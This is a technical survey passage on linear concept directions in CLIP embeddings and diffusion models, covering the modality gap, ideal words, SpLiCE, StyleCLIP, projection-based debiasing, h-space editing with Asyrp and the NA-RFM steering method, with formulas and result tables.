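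Suppose the gap is the same for every scene. A scene $s$ then has a picture vector $x(s) = m(s) + g_I$ and a caption vector $t(s) = m(s) + g_T$, where $m(s)$ is the shared meaning and $g_I$ and $g_T$ are constants. The gap is $g_I - g_T$. Subtracting one caption from another gives

$$t(s_1) - t(s_0) = m(s_1) - m(s_0) = x(s_1) - x(s_0).$$

Subtracting one caption embedding from another, or one picture embedding from another, cancels the constants, so the caption difference equals the picture difference. Subtracting a caption embedding from a picture embedding would leave the whole gap between text and images in the result.

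The dot product of a picture's embedding $x(s)$ with a caption contrast $v$ is $x(s)\cdot v = m(s)\cdot v + g_I \cdot v$. The last term is the same for every picture, so it doesn't change how pictures rank. But it may not be zero, so a positive score on an age contrast does not by itself mean "older than average", and scores for two different concepts are not directly comparable.

Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, checked how constant the gap is. For single picture–caption pairs, the cosine similarity between the pair's gap and the average gap was 0.70. It rose to 0.94 when they first averaged pictures and captions within each object class. The variation among pictures was also close to perpendicular to the gap, which makes the leftover term small. *I Can't Believe There's No Images!* (2022) also supports this idea. Its models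 were trained on caption vectors and then run on picture vectors, and adding a random constant vector to every caption vector during training did little harm until the added vector became very large.

*Linear Spaces of Meanings* (Trager, Perera and colleagues, 2023) uses the cancellation to find a photograph of one particular garment from a description such as "a person wearing [this shirt] sitting on a couch", given five example photographs of the shirt. The method takes the vector of the caption with the ordinary word "shirt", adds the average vector of the five examples and subtracts the average vector of all shirt photographs. It scored 37.0 on a scale where 100 means the right photograph always comes first, against 28.4 for a method that trains a new word for each garment. Without the subtraction, the picture offset stayed in the query and the score fell to 22.1.

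The cancellation fails in at least three situations:

- **Single pairs.** A cosine similarity of 0.70 means that the part of a pair's gap that is peculiar to the pair is about as long as the part that all pairs share. The peculiar part does not cancel, so a difference between two individual captions can be well off the difference between the matching pictures. Averaging over many examples removes most of it.
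- **Comparisons between concepts.** Sharma and Saxena subtracted the pictures' average coordinate along the gap from every picture and left the captions alone. If all class names had the same coordinate along the gap, this would have changed nothing. Instead it changed 27% of predictions and lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 58.7%.
- **Rescaling.** After subtracting or projecting, many methods scale the vectors back to length 1. This divides each vector by a different number, so a constant no longer stays constant. Projecting out the gap direction and rescaling reduced average recall in image–text search from 0.851 to 0.707.

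Closing the gap may not help. *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails* (2026) shifted pictures and captions towards each other on ten classification datasets, and accuracy eventually fell as the gap shrank. However, in Sharma and Saxena's tests, subtracting each modality's full average and rescaling raised classification accuracy by 2.5 points.

### Ideal words

A single caption contrast measures "old" in the context of "person", and the same adjective may shift other nouns differently. Trager and colleagues average over the contexts. Take every combination of an attribute $a$ and an object $o$, such as red, blue and green with bike and house, and encode all the captions. Their approximation is

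$$u_{(a,o)} \approx u_0 + u_a + u_o, \qquad u_a = \frac{1}{n_{\text{obj}}}\sum_{o} u_{(a,o)} - u_0,$$

where $u_0$ is the average of all the caption vectors and $n_{\text{obj}}$ is the number of objects. The object vector $u_o$ comes from the same formula with the roles swapped. Trager and colleagues call $u_a$ and $u_o$ ideal words, because they behave as words would if their meanings simply added up. They are not the vectors of any actual words.

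The difference between two ideal words, $u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{blue}}$, is the mean vector of all the red captions minus the mean vector of all the blue ones. Every object occurs equally often in both sets, so the objects cancel. Trager and colleagues prove that these averages give the additive approximation with the smallest total squared error. The approximation is exact only if changing the colour shifts the caption's vector by the same amount for every object. When it is exact, colour and object are independent given the image under CLIP's probabilities.

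The approximation was tested by classifying pictures whose labels combine an attribute and an object. The pictures came from MIT-States, which has 28,175 possible combinations, and UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes. The full method compares each picture with a caption for every combination. Ideal words need only one vector per attribute and one per object, a total of 360 for MIT-States. The "real words" baseline also uses separate vectors for attributes and objects, but takes them from captions such as "image of a red object".

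| Dataset | Label vectors | Both correct | Attribute correct | Object correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | Full captions | 7.7% | 16.2% | 47.8% |
| MIT-States | Real words | 10.0% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| MIT-States | Ideal words | 11.5% | 21.4% | 50.8% |
| UT Zappos | Full captions | 12.4% | 17.1% | 55.7% |
| UT Zappos | Real words | 8.4% | 10.3% | 51.0% |
| UT Zappos | Ideal words | 10.8% | 19.2% | 55.3% |

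Ideal words beat real words on every measure. On MIT-States they also beat the captions they approximate, perhaps because averaging removes quirks of individual phrases. The table shows that the additive approximation loses little, but CLIP's scores for getting both parts right are low in every case.

Averaging can also separate a word's usual meaning from the meaning of an idiom that contains it. Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes its prompt vectors from a CLIP text encoder, treats "green house" as a phrase with its own meaning. When Trager and colleagues replaced the prompt's vector with $u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$, "green" referred to the colour again. They show example images but give no success rate.

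CLIP's image vectors have the same additive structure. In *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024) averaged the vectors for pictures with a given colour, shape or size. They then used a picture's similarity to each average to predict whether it showed a combination such as "small white bird". This worked perfectly for simple rendered shapes (a mean average precision of 1.00) and fairly well for photographs of birds (0.81). Directions from PCA, which doesn't use labels, scored 0.98 and 0.66. For the rendered shapes, directions for different attributes were roughly perpendicular, but directions for values of the same attribute, such as red and blue, were not. PCA can't reproduce that pattern because it makes all its directions perpendicular.

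### SpLiCE

Bhalla and colleagues tested a blunter kind of addition. They pasted one picture into the top left quarter of a blank canvas and another into the bottom right, and encoded the result. They then looked for the weights that best fit

$$w_a z_a + w_b z_b \approx z_{ab},$$

where $z_a$, $z_b$ and $z_{ab}$ are the vectors of the two pictures and the combined one. For ImageNet photographs the weights averaged 0.48 and 0.45, close to a plain average. For two captions joined end to end, they were 0.59 and 0.47.

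The fit is only moderate, with the weighted sum having a cosine similarity of 0.76 to the true vector for ImageNet and 0.88 for captions. Part of this similarity arises because the vectors lie in a narrow cone. If any two pictures have a similarity of about 0.47, as Liang and colleagues found, the average of two pictures has a similarity of about 0.55 to a third, unrelated one. So 0.76 is evidence of addition, but weaker evidence than it would be if unrelated pictures had a similarity of zero.

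SpLiCE, the method that Bhalla and colleagues built on this property, describes a picture as a short weighted list of words. Its vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large set of web captions, after some filtering. To deal with the modality gap, it subtracts the average picture vector from the picture and the average vocabulary vector from each word, then rescales. It finds the weights $w$ by solving

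$$\min_{w \ge 0}\; \|Cw - z\|^2 + 2\lambda \|w\|_1,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, $z$ is the picture vector, and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the weights. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list, usually of 5 to 20 words. The weights can't be negative, because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning.

The lists can reveal what a dataset contains. "Swimwear" and "bra" were among the ten most common concepts for the class "woman" in CIFAR-100, a standard dataset of small images. Bhalla and colleagues then found that at least 70 of the 600 images in that class showed women in bikinis or underwear, or partly undressed. Researchers can also edit the lists. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced accuracy at detecting glasses from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

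Classification from these lists is nearly as accurate as from the original vectors, but the vectors rebuilt from them are often no closer to the originals than vectors rebuilt from a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues think the lists leave out only non-semantic detail. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, object that a fixed vocabulary can miss real structure. They derive the concepts from the image vectors, by rotating the main directions of variation until each image depends on as few of them as possible. They also found that the vectors of photographs had significantly more directional structure than randomly rotated copies of the same vectors, while the vectors of white-noise images did not.

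### StyleCLIP's global directions

Editing a picture with a caption contrast requires translating the contrast into a generator's latent space. StyleCLIP does this for StyleGAN2's style channels, which Wu and colleagues had matched to attributes with the help of example pictures. Patashnik and colleagues start from two captions instead:

1. Encode a target description and a neutral one, such as "a sports car" and "a car", in all 80 templates. Average each set, subtract, and scale the result to length 1. Call it $\Delta t$.
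2. For each channel $c$, generate 100 pairs of pictures that differ only in that channel, which is five standard deviations higher in one picture than normal and five lower in the other. The average difference between their CLIP vectors is $\Delta i_c$.
3. Score the channel by the dot product $\Delta i_c \cdot \Delta t$.
4. Set the scores below a threshold $\beta$, in absolute value, to zero. The remaining scores form the direction $\Delta s$, and the generator draws the edited picture from $s + \alpha\Delta s$.

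Measuring the channels takes about four hours and is done once per generator. After that, any new pair of captions yields a direction, and an edit takes 72 milliseconds. *Robust Text-driven Image Editing Method that Adaptively Explores Directions in Latent Spaces* (2023) lists the need for a neutral description as a limitation, since the user has to think of one.

The modality gap matters little here because StyleCLIP compares a difference between images with a difference between captions. The method relies on the two differences pointing in roughly the same direction, which Patashnik and colleagues expect only in parts of the space that CLIP's training covered well.

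The threshold $\beta$ controls entanglement. At a high threshold, the direction for "grey hair" changes only the hair, while at a lower one it also adds wrinkles and alters the shape of the face. A lower threshold may be better for an attribute such as age, which involves all of these changes.

Patashnik and colleagues also trained networks that compute a separate edit for each face. For a given caption, the average cosine similarity between edits for different faces ranged from 0.73 (purple hair) to 0.84 (curly hair). That is similar enough for a single direction to work on common attributes, but this failed for specific people. The caption "Trump" produced blond hair and squinting eyes but not his identity. Large changes were also difficult in varied datasets. For example, tigers turned into lions easily but less well into wolves.

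### Projecting out a bias

A caption can also describe something that a classifier should ignore. In the Waterbirds dataset, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the background, water or land, is a misleading clue. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and gender is the misleading clue. Each dataset has four groups, one for each combination of label and clue, and classifiers are usually judged by their accuracy on the group where they do worst.

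Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, place the vectors of the captions that describe the clue, such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female", in the columns of a matrix $A$. They then multiply each class caption by

$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

With one column, this formula projects out a single direction. The picture vectors can stay as they are, since $x \cdot P_0 t = P_0 x \cdot t$. With two columns, the projection removes the contrast between male and female and also what the two captions have in common, which may be useful for recognising a portrait.

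Chuang and colleagues therefore correct the projection with contrastive pairs such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". Writing $d_k$ for the difference between the two caption vectors of pair $k$, and $K$ for the number of pairs, they choose the matrix $P$ that minimises

$$\|P - P_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\|P d_k\|^2.$$

The second term shrinks whatever still differs within the pairs. Trager and colleagues tried something simpler: they averaged each class caption over all versions of the clue, as in the formula for ideal words. The results for a large CLIP model were:

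| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified CLIP | 45.3% | 84.4% | 72.8% | 87.6% |
| Plain projection | 61.4% | 86.4% | 71.1% | 87.0% |
| Corrected projection | 68.8% | 84.5% | 76.1% | 86.2% |
| Ideal words | 64.6% | 88.0% | 83.9% | 85.5% |

Plain projection helped on Waterbirds but slightly worsened both measures on CelebA. The corrected version and ideal words raised worst-group accuracy on both datasets but lowered average accuracy on CelebA by one or two points. None of these methods needs labelled pictures. A small network trained on labelled pictures did much better on Waterbirds, with 86.9% accuracy in the worst group.

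*A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) objects that deleting the dimensions of CLIP's vectors most associated with gender inevitably loses other information. The small changes in average accuracy suggest that the loss can be modest, at least on these two tasks. The paper also raises an objection that is harder to answer, citing a finding that gender bias remained in the distances between "neutralised" word vectors after researchers had removed the gender direction. Similar bias could remain in CLIP's vectors even when worst-group accuracy improves, because the improvement shows only that one classifier depends less on the clue.

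### Can one vector say which object is red?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that some of CLIP's failures follow from its geometry and that no amount of training data can fix them. They list four things that a space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity should represent: which objects a picture contains, which attribute belongs to which object, where the objects are, and negation. They argue that a space that represents the first can't represent any of the other three.

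The argument about attributes, often called attribute binding, has three steps. First, a picture of a car and a ball should be close to the vectors for "car" and "ball" and far from those for all other objects. Kang and colleagues look for the best such position and find that it is the sum of the two object vectors, scaled to length 1. Second, a red car should still be closer to other cars than to other objects, so "red" can only be a small shift, which they take to be a multiple $p$ of the caption vector for "red". "Black" is likewise a shift of size $q$. Third, they add everything up. For objects that are equally likely to be either colour, a red car with a black ball gives, before scaling,

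$$(1-\delta)\left(x_{\text{car}} + x_{\text{ball}}\right) + p\,t_{\text{red}} + q\,t_{\text{black}},$$

where $\delta$ is a small number. A black car with a red ball gives exactly the same sum, so the two pictures have the same vector.

For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues find that two pictures can gain similarity from a shared location only by losing as much from a shared relation. For negation, their requirements force the vector for "not a cat" to be the exact opposite of the vector for "cat". But reversing two vectors leaves their dot product unchanged, so "not a cat" and "not a dog" are only as similar as "cat" and "dog". Kang and colleagues require them to be more similar, since almost everything is neither a cat nor a dog. A search engine could do without that requirement, because with opposite vectors a search for "not a cat" would still rank cats last.

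The conclusion about binding is also broader than what was proved. The requirement for two objects is a set of inequalities, and only the best position has to be exactly the sum. With a finite number of concepts, a position close enough to the sum still satisfies every inequality. A model could add a small vector $b$, perpendicular to the other vectors, to the embeddings of the picture and caption of the red car and black ball, and subtract it from those of the black car and red ball. Each picture would then be slightly closer to its own caption than to the other caption. Kang and colleagues report that their result holds with random noise in the attribute's shift, but $b$ would not be random. So one vector per picture can represent binding in principle, although the model would need extra components for the pairings.

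In practice CLIP does badly, but not always at chance level. Kang and colleagues compared it with NegCLIP, a version trained further on deliberately wrong captions, and with their own remedy, the dense map. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| Test | Chance | CLIP | NegCLIP | Dense map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding, rendered shapes (CLEVR-bind) | 25.0 | 20.2 | 21.8 | 39.9 |
| Binding, natural colours (NCD) | 50.0 | 63.1 | 79.2 | 95.7 |
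| Binding, photographs (VG-attribution) | 50.0 | 61.8 | 72.4 | 68.1 |
| Spatial relations (WhatsUp) | 25.0 | 30.5 | 33.2 | 63.7 |
| Negation (NegBench, COCO) | 25.0 | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 |

NegCLIP still uses one vector per picture, yet it beats the dense map on photographs. It may actually bind colours to objects to some extent, or it may only have learned which colours are typical of which objects. The rendered shapes have no typical colours, and both CLIP and NegCLIP score below chance on them.

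The argument is stronger for concept directions than for CLIP as a whole. A direction for "red" shifts the whole picture's vector by a fixed amount, so adding it to the vector for a picture of a car and a ball gives the same result whichever object the user wants to make red. The additive formula for ideal words has the same limitation if it has separate terms for "red", "black", "car" and "ball".

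The dense map avoids the problem by keeping more than one vector. It compares every word of the caption with every patch of the picture and passes the table of similarities to a small network trained on about 20,000 examples. CLIP's encoders stay unchanged. But Kang and colleagues found the similarities for words such as "left of" uninformative, so they replaced those rows with fixed random numbers, using a different set for each such word. The network learns how to use these numbers during training, so the improvement on spatial relations, from 30.5% to 63.7%, does not come from CLIP's vectors alone.

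## Directions in the bottleneck of diffusion models

In a GAN, the latent vector is the obvious place to add a concept direction. The nearest equivalent in a diffusion model is the noise it starts from, but directions work poorly there. *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space* (Kwon, Jeong and Uh, 2022) identified a better place in the narrow middle of the U-Net and named it h-space. Its directions were trained to match the difference between the CLIP embeddings of two captions. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) showed that a plain average of differences also works in h-space.

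### Why the starting noise works poorly

The starting noise of a diffusion model has some of the properties of a good latent space. With a deterministic sampler, usually DDIM, the same noise always gives the same picture. The sampler also runs almost perfectly in reverse, turning a photograph into the noise that generates it, which avoids most of the difficulty of inverting GANs. Interpolating between two noise images gives pictures that change smoothly.

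Kwon and colleagues point out that adjusting the noise until the picture matches a caption contrast distorts the picture or makes the wrong change. Haas and colleagues took the difference of means between the starting noise of smiling and unsmiling faces, and needed more than 200 labelled examples to get a smile like the one a few examples gave in h-space.

The size of the random noise helps to explain this. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels starts from 196,608 independent random numbers, which form a vector about 443 units long. The average difference over $n$ pairs contains a random remainder about $\sqrt{2 \times 196{,}608/n}$ units long. For one pair that is 627, longer than the noise vector itself. It falls to 125 for 25 pairs and 44 for 200. If the smile shifts the noise by much less than this, the average difference is mostly random remainder.

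### Splitting the denoising step

Kwon and colleagues' method depends on what happens in one denoising step. The noisy picture at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $x_0$ is the clean picture, $\epsilon$ is random noise, and $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as $t$ rises. The U-Net receives $x_t$ and predicts the noise. Writing $\epsilon_t$ for its prediction, the deterministic sampler computes the next, slightly cleaner picture as

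$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad P_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon_t}{\sqrt{a_t}}, \qquad D_t = \sqrt{1-a_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_t.$$

$P_t$ is the model's current prediction of the finished, noise-free image. $D_t$ points back towards the noise and adds back slightly less of it than there was before.

The simplest way to steer would be to add a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the predicted noise. But the prediction appears in both terms with opposite signs, so $x_{t-1}$ changes by only

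$$\left(\sqrt{1-a_{t-1}} - \sqrt{\frac{a_{t-1}(1-a_t)}{a_t}}\right)\Delta\epsilon.$$

In a typical schedule of 1,000 steps, $a_{t-1}$ is about 0.5025 where $a_t$ is 0.5. The two coefficients are then 0.7053 and 0.7089, and all but 0.0036 of the shift cancels. Kwon and colleagues prove that the leftover is negligible at every step, and their remedy is to shift only the first term. They call this the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. With a shift $\Delta h_t$ added to the bottleneck activation $h_t$, the step becomes

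$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{a_{t-1}}\,P_t(h_t + \Delta h_t) + D_t(h_t).$$

The U-Net has to run twice per step, once with the shift to compute $P_t$ and once without it to compute $D_t$.

The proof covers only one step at a time, though, and the small shifts that remain can add up over a thousand steps if they all point the same way. They are also larger when the sampler takes fewer steps. With 50, about a tenth of the shift remains at the same point in the schedule. Haas and colleagues found that edits in h-space work without the asymmetric step. They put the shift into both terms, which needs only one pass of the U-Net. In their side-by-side examples, Asyrp made the edits stronger, but adjusting the steering strength gave very similar pictures. So it's best to think of h-space as the more important discovery, and of the asymmetric step as a way to strengthen edits by doubling the number of U-Net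 passes.

### What Asyrp's shifts do

Kwon and colleagues first tried the asymmetric step with shifts to the predicted noise. This could add a smile to one face, but the same shift distorted others. At the bottleneck, a shift found on one face also added a smile to other faces.

A small added network computes the shift $\Delta h_t$ from the current activation and the step number. For "smiling", training adjusts this network to raise the directional CLIP score of the predicted picture, with the captions "face" and "smiling face", and penalizes other changes to the picture. The U-Net stays fixed. Training on 1,000 pictures takes about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

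They apply the shift only in the early steps, which determine the broad content. Editing stops when the predicted image is within an LPIPS distance of 0.33 from the original, or somewhat later if the two captions are far apart in CLIP's space. The middle steps run as normal, and the last ones add fresh noise, which improves fine detail.

Kwon and colleagues report these properties of h-space:

- The same shift has the same effect on different pictures.
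- Scaling the shift scales the change. Negative multiples, which never occurred in training, reduce the smile.
- Adding the shifts for several attributes produces all of them together, as with "young" and "sad".
- Shifts are similar across denoising steps.
- Random shifts of the same length leave the picture realistic, whereas random shifts to the predicted noise distort it badly.

The evidence for all five is mainly example pictures. In most of these, the small network computed a separate shift for each picture, which is not quite a concept direction in the usual sense. A further test gives better evidence for a fixed direction. They averaged the shifts of 20 random pictures, then averaged over the editing steps as well. For ordinary face attributes, the resulting single vector gave almost the same edits as the separate shifts. They kept the separate shifts because small differences appeared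 for styles outside the training data, such as Pixar characters.

Kwon and colleagues also asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, which retrains the whole diffusion model for each attribute. Asyrp won 95% of overall judgements on ordinary face attributes, 77% on churches and 63% on face edits outside the training data. These figures show that the edits look good, but not whether the attributes are linear. One limitation of Asyrp is that it changes the main object but seldom affects the overall style or the surroundings.

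### Averaging labelled examples

Haas and colleagues use the contrastive method instead of CLIP training. They generate images, record the bottleneck activations at every step, and compute a difference-of-means vector for each step. Together, these vectors make up the direction.

As in InterFaceGAN, classifiers pick out the clearest positive and negative examples, but the method needs no SVM. One classifier scores the generated faces on 40 attributes, such as glasses and smiling, and another estimates which way the head is turned. The directions changed pose, smile, gender, glasses and age. Haas and colleagues could apply four edits to one face in sequence. Some directions also changed correlated attributes, and the researchers reduced this effect by projecting one direction out of another.

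These examples show different people, so they are not matched pairs. For facial expressions, Haas and colleagues used matched pairs from a collection of photographs in which 100 people each pose with a neutral face and several expressions. They ran the sampler in reverse on each photograph, recorded the activations along the way, and subtracted the activations for neutral faces from those for expressive ones. The resulting directions for happiness, sadness and surprise worked on generated faces.

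H-space likely has an advantage over the starting noise because a smile accounts for a much larger share of the variation in its activations than in the noise. Its size is a less likely explanation, because the bottleneck is not small. In the face model it has 512 channels on an 8 by 8 grid, or 32,768 numbers per step, which comes to over 1.6 million across 50 steps. The comparison between the two spaces covers only one attribute, judged by eye on example pictures, so "more than 200" is a rough guide.

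Haas and colleagues generated two faces and swapped all their bottleneck activations, keeping each picture's own noise. Gender and other broad features swapped, but the backgrounds stayed. The backgrounds can stay because a U-Net's skip connections carry detail from its early layers to its late ones, bypassing the bottleneck. This may also explain why Asyrp rarely changes the surroundings.

### Directions without labels

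The two label-free methods in Haas and colleagues' paper resemble GANSpace and SeFa. The first method generates random pictures and runs PCA on the bottleneck activations, separately for each step. Each direction is made up of the components with the same rank, such as the second component from every step. PCA does not guarantee that components of the same rank match across steps, but the results for faces were coherent. The two leading directions changed pose and gender, and others changed age and smile. Random directions of the same length had little effect, and longer ones degraded the picture.

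PCA finds what varies most across many faces, which leaves out small movements such as closing the eyes. The second method therefore works on a single picture and looks for the shifts that change the output most. For small shifts, the effect of the bottleneck on the predicted noise is given by the Jacobian

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \epsilon_t}{\partial h_t},$$

a matrix with one row for each number in the output and one column for each number in the bottleneck. The unit vectors $v$ that maximise $\|J_t v\|$ are its leading right singular vectors. SeFa solves the same problem for a GAN's first layer, where the matrix is simply the layer's weights. Here the matrix is different for every picture and step, and it would have about 6.4 billion entries.

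Haas and colleagues use power iteration to avoid computing the full Jacobian $J_t$. They start with random vectors and repeatedly multiply them by $J_t^\top J_t$, keeping them perpendicular to each other and at length 1. Each multiplication stretches a vector most along the leading singular directions, so the vectors converge to these directions. Automatic differentiation can compute the products $J_t v$ and $J_t^\top J_t v$ without storing $J_t$.

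This produced directions that open and close the eyes or mouth and raise the eyebrows. Each direction came from one face at one step, but it worked at all steps and had a similar effect on other faces. A user can also mark a region, such as the eyes, and search for the shifts that change that region most. In a related method, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) uses curved geometry to find local directions in the noisy picture itself.

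Haas and colleagues found that both of their methods gave directions harder to interpret for images of churches and bedrooms than for faces. They attributed this to the lack of alignment in the church and bedroom images, which is also a problem for GAN methods.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, adapted Voynov and Babenko's method, in which a second network has to recognise which direction produced an edit. In a GAN, the latent vectors follow a known distribution, so shifted vectors are easy to keep within the normal range, but nobody knows the distribution of activations in h-space. In a first attempt on handwritten digits, the method learned a shortcut that turned every digit into the same meaningless pattern, which the second network could easily recognise. Zhang and colleagues fixed this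 with a discriminator that penalises unrealistic pictures.

### h-space in Stable Diffusion

Kwon and colleagues worked with models that each generate one kind of picture and left Stable Diffusion to later research. Stable Diffusion also has a U-Net, but it denoises in a compressed latent space, and the denoising depends on a prompt.

SCALEX, by Zeng and colleagues, uses prompts to read associations from h-space without labelled pictures. It compares the bottleneck activation for a neutral prompt such as "a doctor" with those for "a female doctor" and "a male doctor". The score is the cosine distance to the female version minus the distance to the male one, so a positive score means the neutral prompt is closer to "male". Chefs, construction workers and police officers were closer to male, while teachers were more balanced. Scores from other wordings, such as "a doctor who is a woman", correlated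 with the original ones at 0.72 to 0.92. The score also predicts what the model draws, since the professions closest to male produced the fewest female-looking pictures, as measured with CLIP.

Later work also uses h-space for more than single attributes. *Training-free Content Injection using h-space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) combines the bottleneck activations of two pictures to put the content of one into the other. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network on hundreds of paintings, all with the prompt "A painting", to compute a shift towards a painter's overall style. Asyrp seldom changed overall style, but the training also differs, since this network learns to reproduce the paintings and doesn't use a caption contrast. In a two-dimensional plot of the activations, 500 works each by Van Gogh and Monet formed separate clusters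 at all four noise levels tested. The styles are therefore easy to tell apart at each level, but the direction between them may still change from one level to another.

### NA-RFM

*General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) tested activation directions on the harder task of making a model that takes no prompt or label generate a chosen class of picture. The usual approach is gradient guidance, in which a classifier scores the picture at each step and the sampler computes how to change the noisy image to raise the score. This is slow because many forms of gradient guidance have to backpropagate through the diffusion model at each step. The paper's method, NA-RFM, does the slow part once, in advance.

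The method first needs labelled activations. Generating and classifying thousands of pictures would take a lot of computation when the target is rare, so Wang and colleagues take labelled photographs, add noise and run the U-Net once on each. To see when this works, they trained linear classifiers on the activations of a model for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The classifiers were over 80% accurate at low noise but close to chance at high noise, because little of the photograph remained. Activations recorded during generation predicted the final class even at high noise.

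So NA-RFM learns its direction at one low noise level:

1. Record the activations of one U-Net block for noised photographs of the target and of other things.
2. Fit a regression that predicts from an activation whether the photograph shows the target.
3. Find the directions along which the prediction changes fastest, averaged over the examples.
4. Change the measure of distance between activations so that these directions count for more, and fit the regression again. Wang and colleagues use five rounds.
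5. Combine the top one to five directions into a single unit vector that points towards the target.

NA-RFM's regression method is a recursive feature machine (RFM). During generation, the sampler adds the vector to the same block and then amplifies the resulting change in the predicted image, often several times over. It adjusts the noise term to match, so this method does not need the asymmetric step either.

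Reusing one vector makes sense only if the right direction stays much the same as the noise falls. Wang and colleagues compared directions from different noise levels and found that those from low and intermediate noise were well aligned, while low and high noise were not. They explain this with a simple model in which two classes have average vectors that differ by $\delta$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. At noise level $\sigma$, the direction that best separates the classes is

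$$v_\sigma \propto (\Sigma + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}\delta.$$

Without noise, the formula gives less weight to coordinates that vary a lot within each class. With a lot of noise, its direction approaches that of $\delta$, the ordinary difference of means. Suppose $\delta = (1,1)$ and the variances are 4 and 0.25. The direction is (0.25, 4) without noise and (0.2, 0.8) at $\sigma = 1$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 between the two. At $\sigma = 10$ the direction is nearly parallel to (1,1), and its similarity to the noiseless direction falls to 0.76.

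For the noisiest steps, NA-RFM uses a second signal, noise alignment, which compares two rough predictions of the clean picture. One uses the mean and principal components of the target pictures, and the other uses those of all pictures. At very high noise, the difference between the predictions reduces to a difference of means in pixel space.

The main comparison is with TFG, a recent gradient method. Accuracy is the share of pictures that a separate classifier assigns to the target. The quality scores are FID for the first three tasks and log-KID, a related measure, for the faces. Lower is better for both.

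| Task | TFG accuracy | NA-RFM accuracy | TFG quality score | NA-RFM quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 77.1% | 96.6% | 73.9 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet, four classes | 59.8% | 75.8% | 165 | 98 |
| Four bird species | 2.2% | 14.1% | 259 | 72 |
| Faces, gender and age | 75.2% | 96.0% | −3.9 | −2.0 |
| Faces, gender and hair | 76.0% | 83.3% | −3.6 | −2.4 |

NA-RFM was more accurate on every task, but its faces were lower quality. It was about ten times faster on ImageNet, taking 7.9 seconds per picture instead of 79.7. Preparation took 25 minutes, but the time saved makes up for this after about 22 pictures.

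The comparison is slightly uneven because NA-RFM needs labelled examples of the target, while TFG uses a ready-made classifier. Wang and colleagues also set the strengths separately for each ImageNet class and each combination of face attributes. For men with non-blond hair, the most accurate of the four hair combinations, they used noise alignment without activation steering. On CIFAR-10, however, the activation direction alone reached 94.8%, while noise alignment alone reached at most 80% and produced much worse images.

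On CIFAR-10, steering with NA-RFM's direction gave 90.2% accuracy when applied only in the second half of the steps and 24.2% when applied only in the first half. Asyrp, an earlier h-space method, edits the early steps instead. The two results are compatible, since Asyrp trains its shifts on the early steps, while NA-RFM's direction comes from low noise levels, which occur in the later steps.

The second test showed that h-space isn't always the best place to steer, even in a U-Net. On CIFAR-10, steering at the bottleneck gave 47.4% accuracy, against 97.9% at a block just before it and 95.4% at one after it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck's 4 by 4 grid is too coarse for these small pictures, and that unedited detail from the skip connections dilutes the change. They did steer at the bottleneck for faces, where the grid is 8 by 8.

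The third test replaced the learned direction with a difference of means and targeted the kuvasz, a large white dog and the hardest of the four ImageNet classes. The difference of means produced a recognisable kuvasz in 6.2% of pictures, and many of the dogs stood in the same profile pose. The learned direction produced one in 30.5% of pictures, with more varied poses. The test covered only one class, but the formula for $v_\sigma$ suggests why the learned direction did better. A difference of means includes whatever pose is common in photographs of the breed, while the learned direction can give less weight to features that vary widely within a class.

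### Generators without a bottleneck

The leading image generators are now diffusion transformers such as FLUX, which have no bottleneck. Every block processes the full set of patches, so no layer is the obvious place for a concept direction. Researchers still use h-space in work on U-Nets. *CASL* (2026) uses Asyrp as a baseline for face editing, and *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) builds on Asyrp's three-stage process.

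The asymmetric step does not depend on a U-Net. A flow-matching model predicts a velocity $u$ at noise level $t$, from which the sampler can compute estimates of the clean image, $x_t - t\,u$, and the noise, $x_t + (1-t)\,u$. It could therefore shift the image estimate and leave the noise estimate unchanged.

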